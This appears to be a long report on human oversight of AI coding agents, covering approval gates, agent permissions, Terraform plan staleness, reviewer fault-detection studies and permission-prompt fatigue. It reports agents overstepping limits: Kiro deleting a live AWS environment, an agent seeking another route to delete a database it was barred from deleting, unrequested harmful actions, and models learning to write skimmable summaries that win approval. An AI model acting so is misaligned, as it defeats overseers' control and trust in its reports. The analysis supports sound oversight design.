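People who ask an agent for a change want the change to go ahead and may already have accepted the agent's explanation. If the agent works under its operator's account, GitHub treats the operator as the author of the pull request, and authors cannot approve their own pull requests. Giving the agent a separate account makes the log clearer but removes this protection, because GitHub then treats the operator as an independent reviewer.

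If a repository requires approvals, GitHub does not count the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the pull request. *Review output from Copilot* tells users that another reviewer must approve the pull request. GitHub can enforce this because it has a record of who gave Copilot the task. A company whose agent submits changes through a general-purpose bot account would itself have to record who made each request and reject that person's approval.

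Deployment gates had a similar weakness before agents became common. Until October 2023, a required reviewer on GitHub could start a deployment and then approve it. GitHub's *Actions* (2023) announced a setting to prevent this, but it is still optional. The setting applies to whoever started the deployment, who may not be the person who instructed the agent.

In September 2026 GitHub began allowing Copilot's review to count as a required approval. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes the feature as off by default, and administrators can restrict it to particular files. The announcement does not address pull requests that Copilot wrote. If a repository needs only one approval and accepts Copilot's even on pull requests Copilot wrote, the person who requested the change could be the only human involved. A company with a sign-off rule should leave the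 feature off for production code or also require approval from a human code owner.

### Agents with their operators' permissions

An agent that uses an engineer's login can do whatever the engineer can do, as Kiro reportedly could at AWS. If the engineer can change production directly, so can the agent, and a gate on pull requests will not stop it. The agent's actions will also appear in the log under the engineer's name, which makes it hard to tell afterwards who or what chose them.

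The fix is to give the agent its own account, which can read the system and submit proposals. Only the component that executes approved changes can alter production. The log can then record the agent, the person who instructed it and the approver separately.

A separate account does little good if the agent runs on a machine where it can also read the engineer's passwords. The cloud version of Codex makes passwords and keys available only to the setup scripts and removes them before the agent starts work. On a developer's own machine, a sandbox can keep the agent from reading them. Anthropic recommends sandboxing when a restriction on files or network access must hold no matter how the agent words its commands.

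### Changes after approval

On GitHub, an approval can remain valid after the author edits the code, unless administrators have chosen to dismiss stale approvals. *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, from the open-source security industry group OpenSSF, recommends dismissing them because faulty or malicious code could otherwise enter after the review. With this setting on, GitHub compares the current diff with the approved one and cancels the approval if they differ. *Branch protection rules*, a standard from the UK Health Security Agency, makes the setting compulsory, requires someone to approve the latest edits, and forbids bypassing pull requests.

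If new commits dismiss earlier approvals, reviewers have to look again after even a trivial edit. For complex pull requests with many reviewers, GitHub lets teams keep earlier approvals as long as someone other than the last contributor approves the latest version. GitHub considers dismissal safer for teams worried about unapproved code. Dismissal also suits a senior sign-off rule better, because otherwise the senior engineer's approval could stand while a junior colleague checked the final edits.

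An unchanged diff can have a new effect if the live system has changed. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* therefore advises engineers to check the final plan before applying it, even if they examined an earlier one during code review. Saving the plan makes the result more likely to match what was approved, because Terraform will then make only the changes in the saved file.

Terraform also refuses to apply some outdated saved plans. According to a reply in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, kansberry's thread on HashiCorp's forum, Terraform gives each new version of its records a higher serial number and stores the current number in the plan. If the numbers differ when someone applies the plan, Terraform stops.

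This check compares records, so it can miss a change that someone makes by hand in the cloud account. IBM notes that newer versions of Terraform report outside changes only when they relate to something the plan would modify, so a plan that mentions none doesn't prove that there were none. The team should apply a plan soon after the reviewer approves it. If there is a delay, the team should compute a new plan and ask the reviewer to approve it.

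### Emergency access

Waiting for approval can prolong an outage, so companies need a faster route for emergencies. GitHub administrators have one by default, since they can bypass branch rules and deploy without reviewers' approval. A company can remove both powers, but it then needs another way to act when no reviewer is available. Either way, the agent should not have an administrator's account, or it could use the emergency route for ordinary work.

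A safer arrangement gives named engineers emergency permissions that expire after a few hours. Using them requires a stated reason and alerts colleagues. The next day, someone who was not involved reviews the changes. This review is too late to prevent harm, but it shows whether people are using the permissions for convenience.

If a reviewer has requested changes to a pull request and is unavailable, GitHub by default lets anyone with write permission dismiss the objection. This keeps work moving, but it also lets colleagues override a senior engineer's refusal. Administrators can restrict dismissal to particular people.

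Emergency changes also leave Terraform's files out of date. If an engineer enlarges an overloaded database by hand during an outage, Terraform's next ordinary plan will propose shrinking it again, because plans are designed to make the system match the files. Terraform's "refresh-only" mode updates its records after such a change, but someone still has to write the new size into the files. Otherwise a reviewer could later approve an unrelated edit and bring the overload back.

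### Advice that a person carries out

An agent that cannot change production can still contribute to an outage if an engineer follows its bad advice, as happened at Amazon with the outdated wiki. A gate on the agent's actions does not apply, because a person makes the change. DevToCash describes an on-call engineer copying an agent's command into a terminal at three in the morning, and objects that this is tedious and invites copying errors. The lack of a second reader is more serious, since a tired engineer is unlikely to question a plausible command.

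The fix is to require approval for the operation, regardless of who proposes it. If every production change must go through the same pipeline, an engineer who enters the agent's suggestion by hand gets the same computed plan and needs the same approval as the agent would. According to a reply in *Upgrading AWS RDS instance size, should I be using Terraform?*, an automatic rule that blocks any plan to delete a database is reliable only if the company makes everyone use the pipeline, because otherwise someone can forget to run the check.

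Proposals should also give the source of each important assumption, including any that came from an AI tool's advice, because reviewers can spot an unexpected deletion in a computed plan but cannot tell from the plan whether an assumption is false.

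## How many faults a careful reviewer finds

If every harmful change comes up for sign-off, the reviewer has enough time, and nobody resents a refusal, the catch rate depends only on *r*, how often the reviewer notices the fault. Researchers estimate *r* by planting known faults in code, asking people to review it, and counting the faults they find.

### Planted faults in ordinary code

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change made up of five short Java files. The researchers had planted two faults without telling the reviewers. In one file, a discount rule left out customers at membership level 2, who should have got 10 per cent off according to the comment above the code. In another, a missing `break` statement doubled the shipping cost for orders to the UK.

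About half the reviewers missed each fault, with 52 finding the discount fault and 50 finding the shipping fault. Only 26 found both, and 30 found neither. The task was easy in some respects, since no file was longer than 63 lines and both faults were visible in the change itself. The researchers also excluded people who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the review. However, volunteers reading an invented program have less at stake than engineers who will be on call when the change goes live.

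If two such reviewers worked independently, at least one would find a given fault about 73 per cent of the time. The real gain from a second reviewer is probably smaller, because faults that are hard for one person to see tend to be hard for others too.

Finding faults is also a small part of what code review does. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) cites earlier research that found only about 15 per cent of the edits resulting from review correct how a program behaves. Most of the others improve its structure or documentation. A long list of review comments is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer would have caught a fault that causes an outage.

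### File order, size, speed and instructions

Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and the order affects which faults reviewers find. Fregnan and colleagues showed half the reviewers the discount file first and the other half the same file last. When it came first, 61 per cent found its fault, compared with 36 per cent when it came last. The difference for the shipping fault was smaller and could be due to chance. Most participants believed that position had not affected them. A company can easily apply this result by putting the riskiest file first, as long as the agent that wrote the change doesn't choose the order.

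The order effect appeared in a change of at most about 300 lines, and agents often submit much larger ones. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) summarise large studies of human review in which a smaller share of the comments on bigger changes were useful. Size probably hinders reviewers most when a fault involves several places in the code. Fregnan and colleagues describe an experiment by Baum and colleagues that linked working memory to finding such faults, but only weakly to finding others.

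The evidence on reviewing speed is less clear. In the Java experiment, people who took longer were no more likely to find either fault. Khojah and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners reading Python code, some of it labelled as AI-generated though people had written all of it. The label made participants look at complex passages for up to 60 per cent longer. Closer reading normally shortens the jumps the eyes make across the code, but the label did not change their length. Many participants nevertheless said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly. The researchers did not measure how many faults people found, so the extra time may have helped in some way that eye movements don't show. Still, requiring a minimum reading time would not reliably ensure a careful review.

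Reviewers seem to find more faults when they are told what to look for. *Less is More* (2022) divided 150 participants into four groups. One received no special instruction, one was asked to look for security problems, and two were asked to do the same and given a checklist. The instruction alone made people far more likely to find a vulnerability, and adding a checklist did not significantly improve on that. A company could apply this by asking the senior engineer a specific question with each sign-off request, such as whether the change could delete customer data.

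### Checking an agent's work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the experiment closest to reviewing agent-written code. The researchers gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests did not detect. The researchers had warned participants that passing these tests didn't prove the code correct, and participants could read the code, edit it, run it with their own inputs, or question the agent.

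Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 per cent. A reviewer signing off a change needs to recognise a fault but not repair it, and participants still recognised the fault in only about 45 per cent of cases. The share fixed ranged from 8 per cent for the hardest fault to 75 per cent for the easiest.

Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 cases, so few of the failures came from laziness, but they often checked the wrong thing. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence that exposed the fault in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't see what it meant.

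Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five for 34 of the 43 faulty solutions that they handed in with a rating. A senior engineer's confidence in an approval may therefore be weak evidence that the change is safe.

Participants who fixed a fault spent almost 11 minutes on the task, compared with about six for those who missed it. Some of the difference may be repair time, so it doesn't show that slower reading finds more faults. Feedback looks more promising. After participants saw the results of their first three solutions, the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent, although practice may explain some of the improvement. Their checks were better targeted but no more frequent. Companies could likewise tell reviewers which of the changes they approved later caused problems.

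The experiment probably understates what a senior engineer could do, since participants were 35 or younger and some were beginners. They had also requested the code themselves, so they resembled an agent's operator more than an independent reviewer.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found similar detection rates with a web-browsing agent. They ran three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants worked with the agent on tasks such as comparing the cost of annual passes and daily tickets at an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

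The researchers then tested three ways of summarising the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised the error 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 per cent with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the types of summary, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because a sensible sequence of steps can include one that the agent carried out badly.

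For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into the full record of the agent's actions. Participants found errors faster with this display than with the original. But judging by the published averages, they recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the original. The researchers suspect that ticks beside requirements the agent had not met contributed to this higher confidence. A summary at an approval gate could also make reviewers more confident in faulty work if it repeats the agent's claims without testing them.

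### What experienced developers do in practice

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and all used agents for professional work at least weekly. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. The developers rarely watched an agent work, partly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

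Many developers reviewed the results using the shortcuts that Mitchell and colleagues cite, trusting the agent's plan and relying on tests that passed. They also skimmed summaries and lists of functions for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent in unfamiliar areas because they could not judge its work, and one developer had released a feature in a programming language learned only a month earlier.

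One developer said that test results are easier to review than the code itself. Relying on test results is reasonable when the tests are good and someone else has checked them. But if the agent wrote both the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues rely on knowing exactly how the code behaves. Others reviewed an agent's additions to old, complicated systems more strictly than a person's, but were less strict with prototypes. They also complained that each correction could alter other parts of the code, so they had to read everything again.

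The interviews show which habits exist, but not how common they are or how many faults they let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and agents have improved considerably since the summer of 2025. Better agents could make these shortcuts safer by producing fewer faults, but they also give reviewers less practice at finding them.

Surveys suggest that reviewers are more suspicious of AI-written code than these habits imply. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents were less willing to accept a change without further explanation if AI had written it, even when it had passed its tests. The gap was widest for edits meant to reorganise code without changing its behaviour, where 146 people rated the AI's version lower and 21 rated it higher. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports 11.8 per cent more rounds of discussion for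 AI-generated code than for human-written code.

In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), 111 master's students and 14 professionals chose between two fixes for each of four security flaws. AI models had written all the fixes, but after each choice the researchers said that a person had written one of the two. Most participants ignored this information, but some switched to the supposedly human fix, although the code hadn't changed. An "AI-assisted" label may therefore make some reviewers distrust a change without helping them find its faults.

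### Seniority and familiarity

Senior sign-off is based on the assumption that experienced engineers find more faults, but there is little direct evidence that they do. Fregnan and colleagues recorded how long their participants had worked as developers, used Java and reviewed code, and none of these predicted who would find either fault. But the estimates are imprecise. For the discount fault, the effect of each step up the scale of reviewing experience could have been anything from lowering the odds of detection by a third to raising them by about 60 per cent.

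In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who rated themselves as beginners in Python fixed 17 per cent of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent. This fits the rule's assumption that senior engineers catch more faults, but the advanced group had only seven members, and skill in Python is not the same as seniority. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so a company should not assume that its heaviest users of agents are its best reviewers.

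Both experiments used code that nobody had seen before, so senior engineers couldn't draw on their knowledge of the system, which is likely their main advantage. Such knowledge might have exposed the outdated wiki advice at Amazon. A fair test would compare senior and junior engineers from the same company on faults in systems they maintain. Until someone runs one, choosing reviewers for their knowledge of the affected system makes more sense than choosing them for their grade.

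Using agents may erode this knowledge. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people who let an agent write code for a web-development task with people who used a chatbot but had to write the code themselves. The agent users understood the result less well. Among them, novices submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood it less. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also described feeling distant from code they had not written, and one spent a long time working out how to change a font size. If senior engineers delegate most of their own coding, they may gradually lose the familiarity that makes their approval valuable.

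### How often a maintainer would refuse

Reviewers find plenty to object to in agent-written code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test from Cognition, an AI coding company, of whether a software project's maintainer would merge an agent's change. The agent works alone on a real problem from an open-source project. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines tests the agent has not seen with criteria written by maintainers. These cover whether the change behaves correctly, breaks anything that used to work, builds cleanly and follows the project's conventions.

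Cognition released the FrontierCode 2.0 benchmark in October 2026. The next month, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 49.1 per cent on the benchmark for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. If that score is read as a pass rate, a maintainer would refuse about half the changes from one of the strongest public models.

FrontierCode uses hard problems, and a maintainer may refuse a change for clumsy style that would never cause an outage, so the score doesn't mean that half of an agent's everyday changes are dangerous. It matters more for the reviewer's workload. If many changes need corrections for ordinary reasons, the reviewer has less attention for the rare dangerous fault and has to read every corrected version again.

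### The New Relic survey

Articles about AI-written code often cite two figures from June 2026: 94 per cent of technology leaders rate AI code above human-written code at review, and 78 per cent report more incidents after it goes live. Together, these figures seem to show that AI code looks better to reviewers than it is and then breaks in production.

Both figures come from New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding* (2026). New Relic sells software for monitoring live systems, so it benefits if companies worry about failures there. It commissioned Hanover Research to run an online survey of 200 technology decision-makers in the United States, all at manager level or above. Faros AI's *The AI code quality mirage* breaks down the 94 per cent, with 61 per cent rating AI-generated code "somewhat higher" in quality and 33 per cent "much higher". New Relic says this rating reflects how clear the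 code seemed during review, not how it performs in operation. The incident figure is based on what the same managers reported about their companies, as Tarre explains in *AI code praised in review, but faults rise in production* (2026). Of those surveyed, 86 per cent also said that senior staff were spending more time fixing code.

The survey cannot show that favourable reviews let the incidents through. In the blog post *The Rollback Is the Product*, the software developer paddo (2026) points out that the data do not link any reviewed change to its later failure. The managers may have praised one set of changes and had trouble with another. They also may not have reviewed any code themselves, so their opinion of its clarity may differ from that of the engineers who approved it.

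Incidents may also increase because companies release more changes. If a company releases twice as many changes and the same share of them fail, it will have twice as many incidents even if AI-written code is no worse than human-written code. A useful comparison would follow individual changes from review to production, record who or what wrote them, and compare failure rates among changes of similar size and risk.

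### Faults that a diff cannot show

Careful reviewers miss some faults because the evidence is not in the diff, and problems with load are a common example. A diff may show a new database query, but not that the production table has 100 million rows or that the website will run the query on every page view. The same query can run instantly on a test copy with a thousand rows but halt the production database. To foresee this, a reviewer has to know the table's size and the traffic, or ask for a measurement.

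Reviewers can also miss faults caused by hidden dependencies. paddo describes Cloudflare's outage of November 2025, which began with a change to database permissions. The change made a query return duplicate rows, which made a generated file too large for another program to handle. That program crashed, and the outage lasted nearly six hours. A diff of the permissions would not have shown the file or the program that read it. In an AWS outage a month earlier, two copies of the same automation ran at once. One applied an outdated plan, and the other then deleted the address record that had just gone live. This fault depended on timing, so it would be hard to see in code that appears correct when one copy runs alone.

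In these outages, the software defect existed before the event that triggered it. A reviewer might have noticed the defect when someone first wrote the code, but a reviewer of the triggering change would probably have missed it unless they knew about the other system. A senior engineer who remembers how the two systems are connected has an advantage.

Live data also contains unusual cases that test data lacks. Suppose an agent writes a change that sends each customer's receipts to the email address on file. The code may work for every record in the test database but fail for thousands of old accounts that have no address. The reviewer can ask how many such accounts exist, but will not see from the diff that they need to ask.

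Yang and colleagues provide some evidence that bugs a reader cannot infer from the diff are common in company software. They collected 1,000 bugs from open-source projects and 800 from private repositories at one large company, then tested AI reviewers on the changes that had introduced them. The private repositories had far more of these hard-to-infer bugs, and the AI reviewers' detection rates there were up to 25.5 per cent lower. Human reviewers are likely to face the same obstacle, although those who know the company's systems can supply some of the missing context from memory.

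*PROBE* (2026) compared bugs that coding agents found with those that human maintainers had fixed. Bugs that appear only in a specific environment made up 10.8 per cent of the human set but 0.7 per cent of the agents' findings. This suggests that some faults become visible only when the software runs under the right conditions. It doesn't show that people would have spotted these bugs by reading, because maintainers often learn of a bug when running software fails.

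Reviewers can also work from more than a diff. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes a small experiment by Hanam and colleagues in which 11 practitioners and students reviewed code with and without an analysis of what each change affected elsewhere in the program. With the analysis, they worked quickly and found more bugs. For changes to live systems, a load test or a trial on a recent copy of the data would provide evidence that reading the code cannot.

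### Harmful changes that still go live

A simple formula gives the number of harmful changes that get past review:

harmful changes released = changes × harmful share × (1 − catch rate)

The illustrative team reviews 240 changes a week, of which 5 per cent, or 12, are harmful. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of the harmful changes, they release the other 40 per cent, or 4.8 a week.

A 60 per cent catch rate is better than reviewers achieved in either coding experiment. The team would release 6.2 harmful changes a week at the 48 per cent average from the Java study, and 7.3 at the 39 per cent from the study of agent-written code. These rates are only rough guides because they come from small, artificial tasks. A command to delete a live database is easier to recognise than a missing refund, and a fault that depends on load may be almost impossible to see.

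The experiments also measured reviewers who were shown the faulty code and had no reason to hold back an objection. At work, some changes bypass the gate, some get too little time, and some objections go unspoken. If each of these problems is avoided 90 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, reviewers would have to recognise 82 per cent of the faults to reach a catch rate of 60 per cent. If they recognise half, the catch rate falls to 36 per cent and the team releases 7.6 harmful changes a week.

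When agents make more changes, more harmful ones get through, even if each review is as good as before. If the agents double their output to 480 changes a week and 5 per cent are still harmful, reviewers who catch 60 per cent of the harmful changes will miss 9.6 a week. To bring that back to 4.8, they would have to catch 80 per cent while reading twice as many changes.

A lower harmful share could offset the extra volume. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to the merged pull requests that introduced them. Agents' pull requests introduced bugs less often than people's in every quarter of the projects' development, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last. These pull requests had already passed each project's merge process, and agents may have received easier tasks, so the result does not show the harmful share before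 review. But if agents halved the team's harmful share to 2.5 per cent, the team could release 480 changes a week with the same 60 per cent catch rate and still let through 4.8 harmful ones.

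## How attention falls when approvals are frequent

Experiments on code review usually give people only a few short programs, but a senior engineer who signs off agents' changes reviews them for months, and nearly all of them are sound. Under these conditions, four mechanisms can lower *r*, the share of faults the reviewer recognises. People miss more faults when faults are rare, and their attention may decline the longer they work. They may also trust the agent that proposed the change, or stop reading a prompt they have answered many times. Each mechanism calls for a different remedy, so a company needs to know which one it faces.

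### Rare faults

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for target items in an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, the share of targets that people missed rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect. In a game that involves looking for illegal items, players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

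Boredom may be the main reason people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people each search 1,420 screens for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared on 10 per cent of screens for some participants and 50 per cent for others. After a quarter of the screens, the researchers asked whether participants had been thinking about something else. People missed more Ts when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity.

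Some misses happen simply because people who keep answering "absent" get quicker at it and sometimes press the button too soon. They catch some of these mistakes if they can correct their last answer. An approval gate could easily allow similar corrections by holding each approved change for a minute or two so the reviewer can withdraw the approval.

The miss rate might not rise fourfold when engineers review agents' changes. A review takes minutes, compared with about three seconds to find a letter, and harmful changes don't share a common appearance as the letter does. But if the miss rate rises at all as harmful changes become rarer, better agents will bring less benefit than a company might expect. On the illustrative team, reviewers who catch 60 per cent of the 12 harmful changes a week let through 4.8. If the agents improve and only six changes a week are harmful, reviewers let through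 2.4 at the same catch rate. But if they catch only 30 per cent because faults are rarer, they let through 4.2, and most of the improvement is lost.

The plentiful clumsy code that reviewers find in agents' changes may not keep them alert to dangerous faults. Players of the game seemed to adjust their search to how often each item appeared. Reviewers who mostly find style problems may likewise learn to look for those.

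### Time on the task

The classic evidence that attention declines with time grew out of radar work in the Second World War. Mackworth asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) recounts that their performance dropped after 30 minutes and that Mackworth recommended limiting such shifts to half an hour. The task resembles watching an agent run, ready to stop it, because the signal is brief and comes whether or not the observer is ready. It is less like reviewing a change awaiting approval, which stays on the screen until the reviewer has finished with it.

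Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no such decline when people set their own pace. They studied 360 specialists reading mammograms from about 1.07 million women in the English screening programme. The specialists' cancer detection rate did not change over as many as 200 cases read without a 20-minute break, which for most of them meant more than two hours of work. Their time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. The share of women they called back for further tests also fell, from 4.7 per cent to 3.2, so their overall accuracy improved during a session. These specialists were also looking for something rare, since fewer than one woman in a hundred had cancer.

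However, the specialists seem to have become more reluctant to raise a concern as a session went on. In England this had no measurable effect on cancer detection. In a Norwegian programme, where callbacks also fell, detection dropped by about 5 per cent in relative terms over the first 100 cases. Detection might drop further among engineers who grow reluctant to object during an afternoon of reviews, because they have less practice at the task than these specialists.

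Errors do seem to increase on very long days. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainee radiologists on shifts of more than ten hours. The rate of major discrepancies in their reports was 2 per cent in the last two hours, compared with 1 per cent earlier. Another study, of almost three million examinations, linked such discrepancies to longer shifts and heavier workloads.

### Trust in the machine and the habit of approving

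Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough, and it should appear from the first approval. Habituation is a weakening response to something repeated, so it should grow with the number of prompts. In an experiment relevant to both, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more prompts.

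Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Habituation could explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent, but the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Automation bias is a better explanation than repetition for the 83 per cent who approved the command so early. The setting may also have mattered, since the testers had nothing of their own to lose in a test environment. Separating these causes requires an experiment that varies the machine's advice. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave participants an automated aid that was 85 per cent reliable, but only in half of the trials, so they could compare the same person's decisions with and without advice. A company could similarly show reviewers comparable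 faulty changes with and without the agent's reassuring summary.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It missed 116, and adding the testers' judgement would have stopped only six of those. But Anthropic makes both the agent and the check, and these commands were chosen to be obvious. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17 per cent in a separate test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions.

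The testers who did worst had answered at least 50 prompts in one session. A senior engineer on the illustrative team reviews 24 changes a week and has 25 minutes for each. The experiment is therefore more relevant to approving every action an agent takes than to signing off on its changes.

### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts, and its August figure was 97 per cent. Both figures cover only the prompts that users still see. Anthropic also found that, by the summer, 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. Long-standing users let the agent run without manual approval about twice as often as new ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses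 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. Some users had chosen it to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, though. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 per cent. More generally:

approval rate = 1 − *h* × *c* − (1 − *h*) × *w*

Here *h* is the share of changes that are harmful, *c* is the catch rate, and *w* is the share of sound changes that the reviewer refuses. On the illustrative team, *h* is 0.05. If the reviewers catch 60 per cent of harmful changes and never refuse a sound one, they approve 97 per cent of all changes. If falling attention halves their catch rate to 30 per cent, the approval rate rises only to 98.5 per cent, but harmful releases rise from 4.8 to 8.4 a week. Refusals fall from about seven a week to about four.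 A manager would see the same fall if the agents had started making half as many harmful changes.

To tell whether reviewers approve changes carelessly or because the changes are sound, a company needs to test them on changes whose quality it already knows. It should measure how many harmful changes and how many sound changes they refuse, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every harmful one.

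Software, like managers, can wrongly treat past approvals as a guide to what people want. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. How closely people checked an agent depended partly on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. The researchers conclude that permission systems shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. A tool that learns from approvals an engineer gave while tired and inattentive would keep allowing similar changes.

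Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of sessions with the automated check contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. However, users chose their own mode, and those with riskier work may have preferred to approve each action themselves.

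### Asking less often

If frequent prompts wear people out, asking less often should help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly about a trip. One group had to approve every action. In another, an AI model let eight routine actions through and asked about the other ten. The rest wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

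People who wrote rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but they were the least protective. They approved 67 per cent of prompts about unrequested actions, compared with 40 per cent for people who saw every action and 46 per cent for those with the AI filter. They had set 81 per cent of their rules to "ask", which put off most of the decisions.

Some of these approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone, for example, let the agent make an unrequested but harmless call to the airport to confirm a flight. The three groups also differed in more than the number of prompts, and Yan filled part of the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended. Still, the whole session required only about two minutes of decisions, too little to tire anyone. Reducing the number of prompts is unlikely to be enough if people approve so much when they are fresh.

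The "never" rules, by contrast, blocked 31 unrequested actions without anyone having to pay attention. The equivalent for production systems is to remove an agent's permission to delete a database, so that no reviewer has to refuse the request.

### Brandwine's argument

In June 2026 Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, told The Register, a technology news site, that keeping a human in the loop "isn't necessarily the gold standard". He argued that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* summarises the interview.

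In Brandwine's comparison, an emergency-room nurse responds to every alarm on the first day, but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms and eventually misses a real emergency. Sociologists call this normalisation of deviance, in which shortcuts become normal practice because nothing bad happens when people take them. Similarly, a reviewer who skims ten sound changes is falsely reassured that skimming is safe.

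The Next Web's summary contains no measurements to support the argument. Anthropic's experimental results agree with the argument, but the mammography study's do not, since its specialists worked for hours without missing more cancers. Brandwine's description therefore fits rapid prompts about single commands better than reviews that engineers do at their own pace.

Amazon has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It sells Kiro and the cloud services on which customers run agents, and every compulsory approval makes agents slower and less attractive. *'Get the foundation right'* (Moore, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, urged companies to be bold in deploying AI and said its safety could not depend on an "emergency brake". Brandwine also spoke of weighing the risk of untested software against the risk of falling behind. Executives at Google and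 Microsoft have made similar arguments, but their companies sell agents too, so their agreement adds little independent support.

Commercial interest is a reason to ask for data, but it doesn't justify dismissing the argument, and Brandwine spoke openly about agents' failings. In one example, an agent that has to upgrade a database fixates on deleting and recreating it. If told that it lacks permission to delete the database, the agent looks for another way to do so. Kiro had reportedly deleted and recreated a live environment at AWS six months earlier.

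AWS security guidance on coding agents still recommends requiring approval of pull requests as a human checkpoint. This is compatible with Brandwine's objection if the objection is to approving a stream of actions, not to code review. For such a stream, Amazon prefers to limit each agent's permissions and hold the person who deployed the agent responsible.

### Losing the skill to review

A tired reviewer can recover overnight, but Mitchell and colleagues describe a slower loss of skill, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Engineers need to be skilled at the work itself to judge an agent's work, and they may lose that skill if they mainly approve what the agent produces. As the agent improves, they have to step in less often, which leaves them least prepared for the rare failures when they are most needed. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

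Mitchell and colleagues add that poor approvals could also make agents harder to oversee. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train a model, the model may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Tired reviewers would approve more changes with such summaries, and the next round of training would reinforce the pattern.

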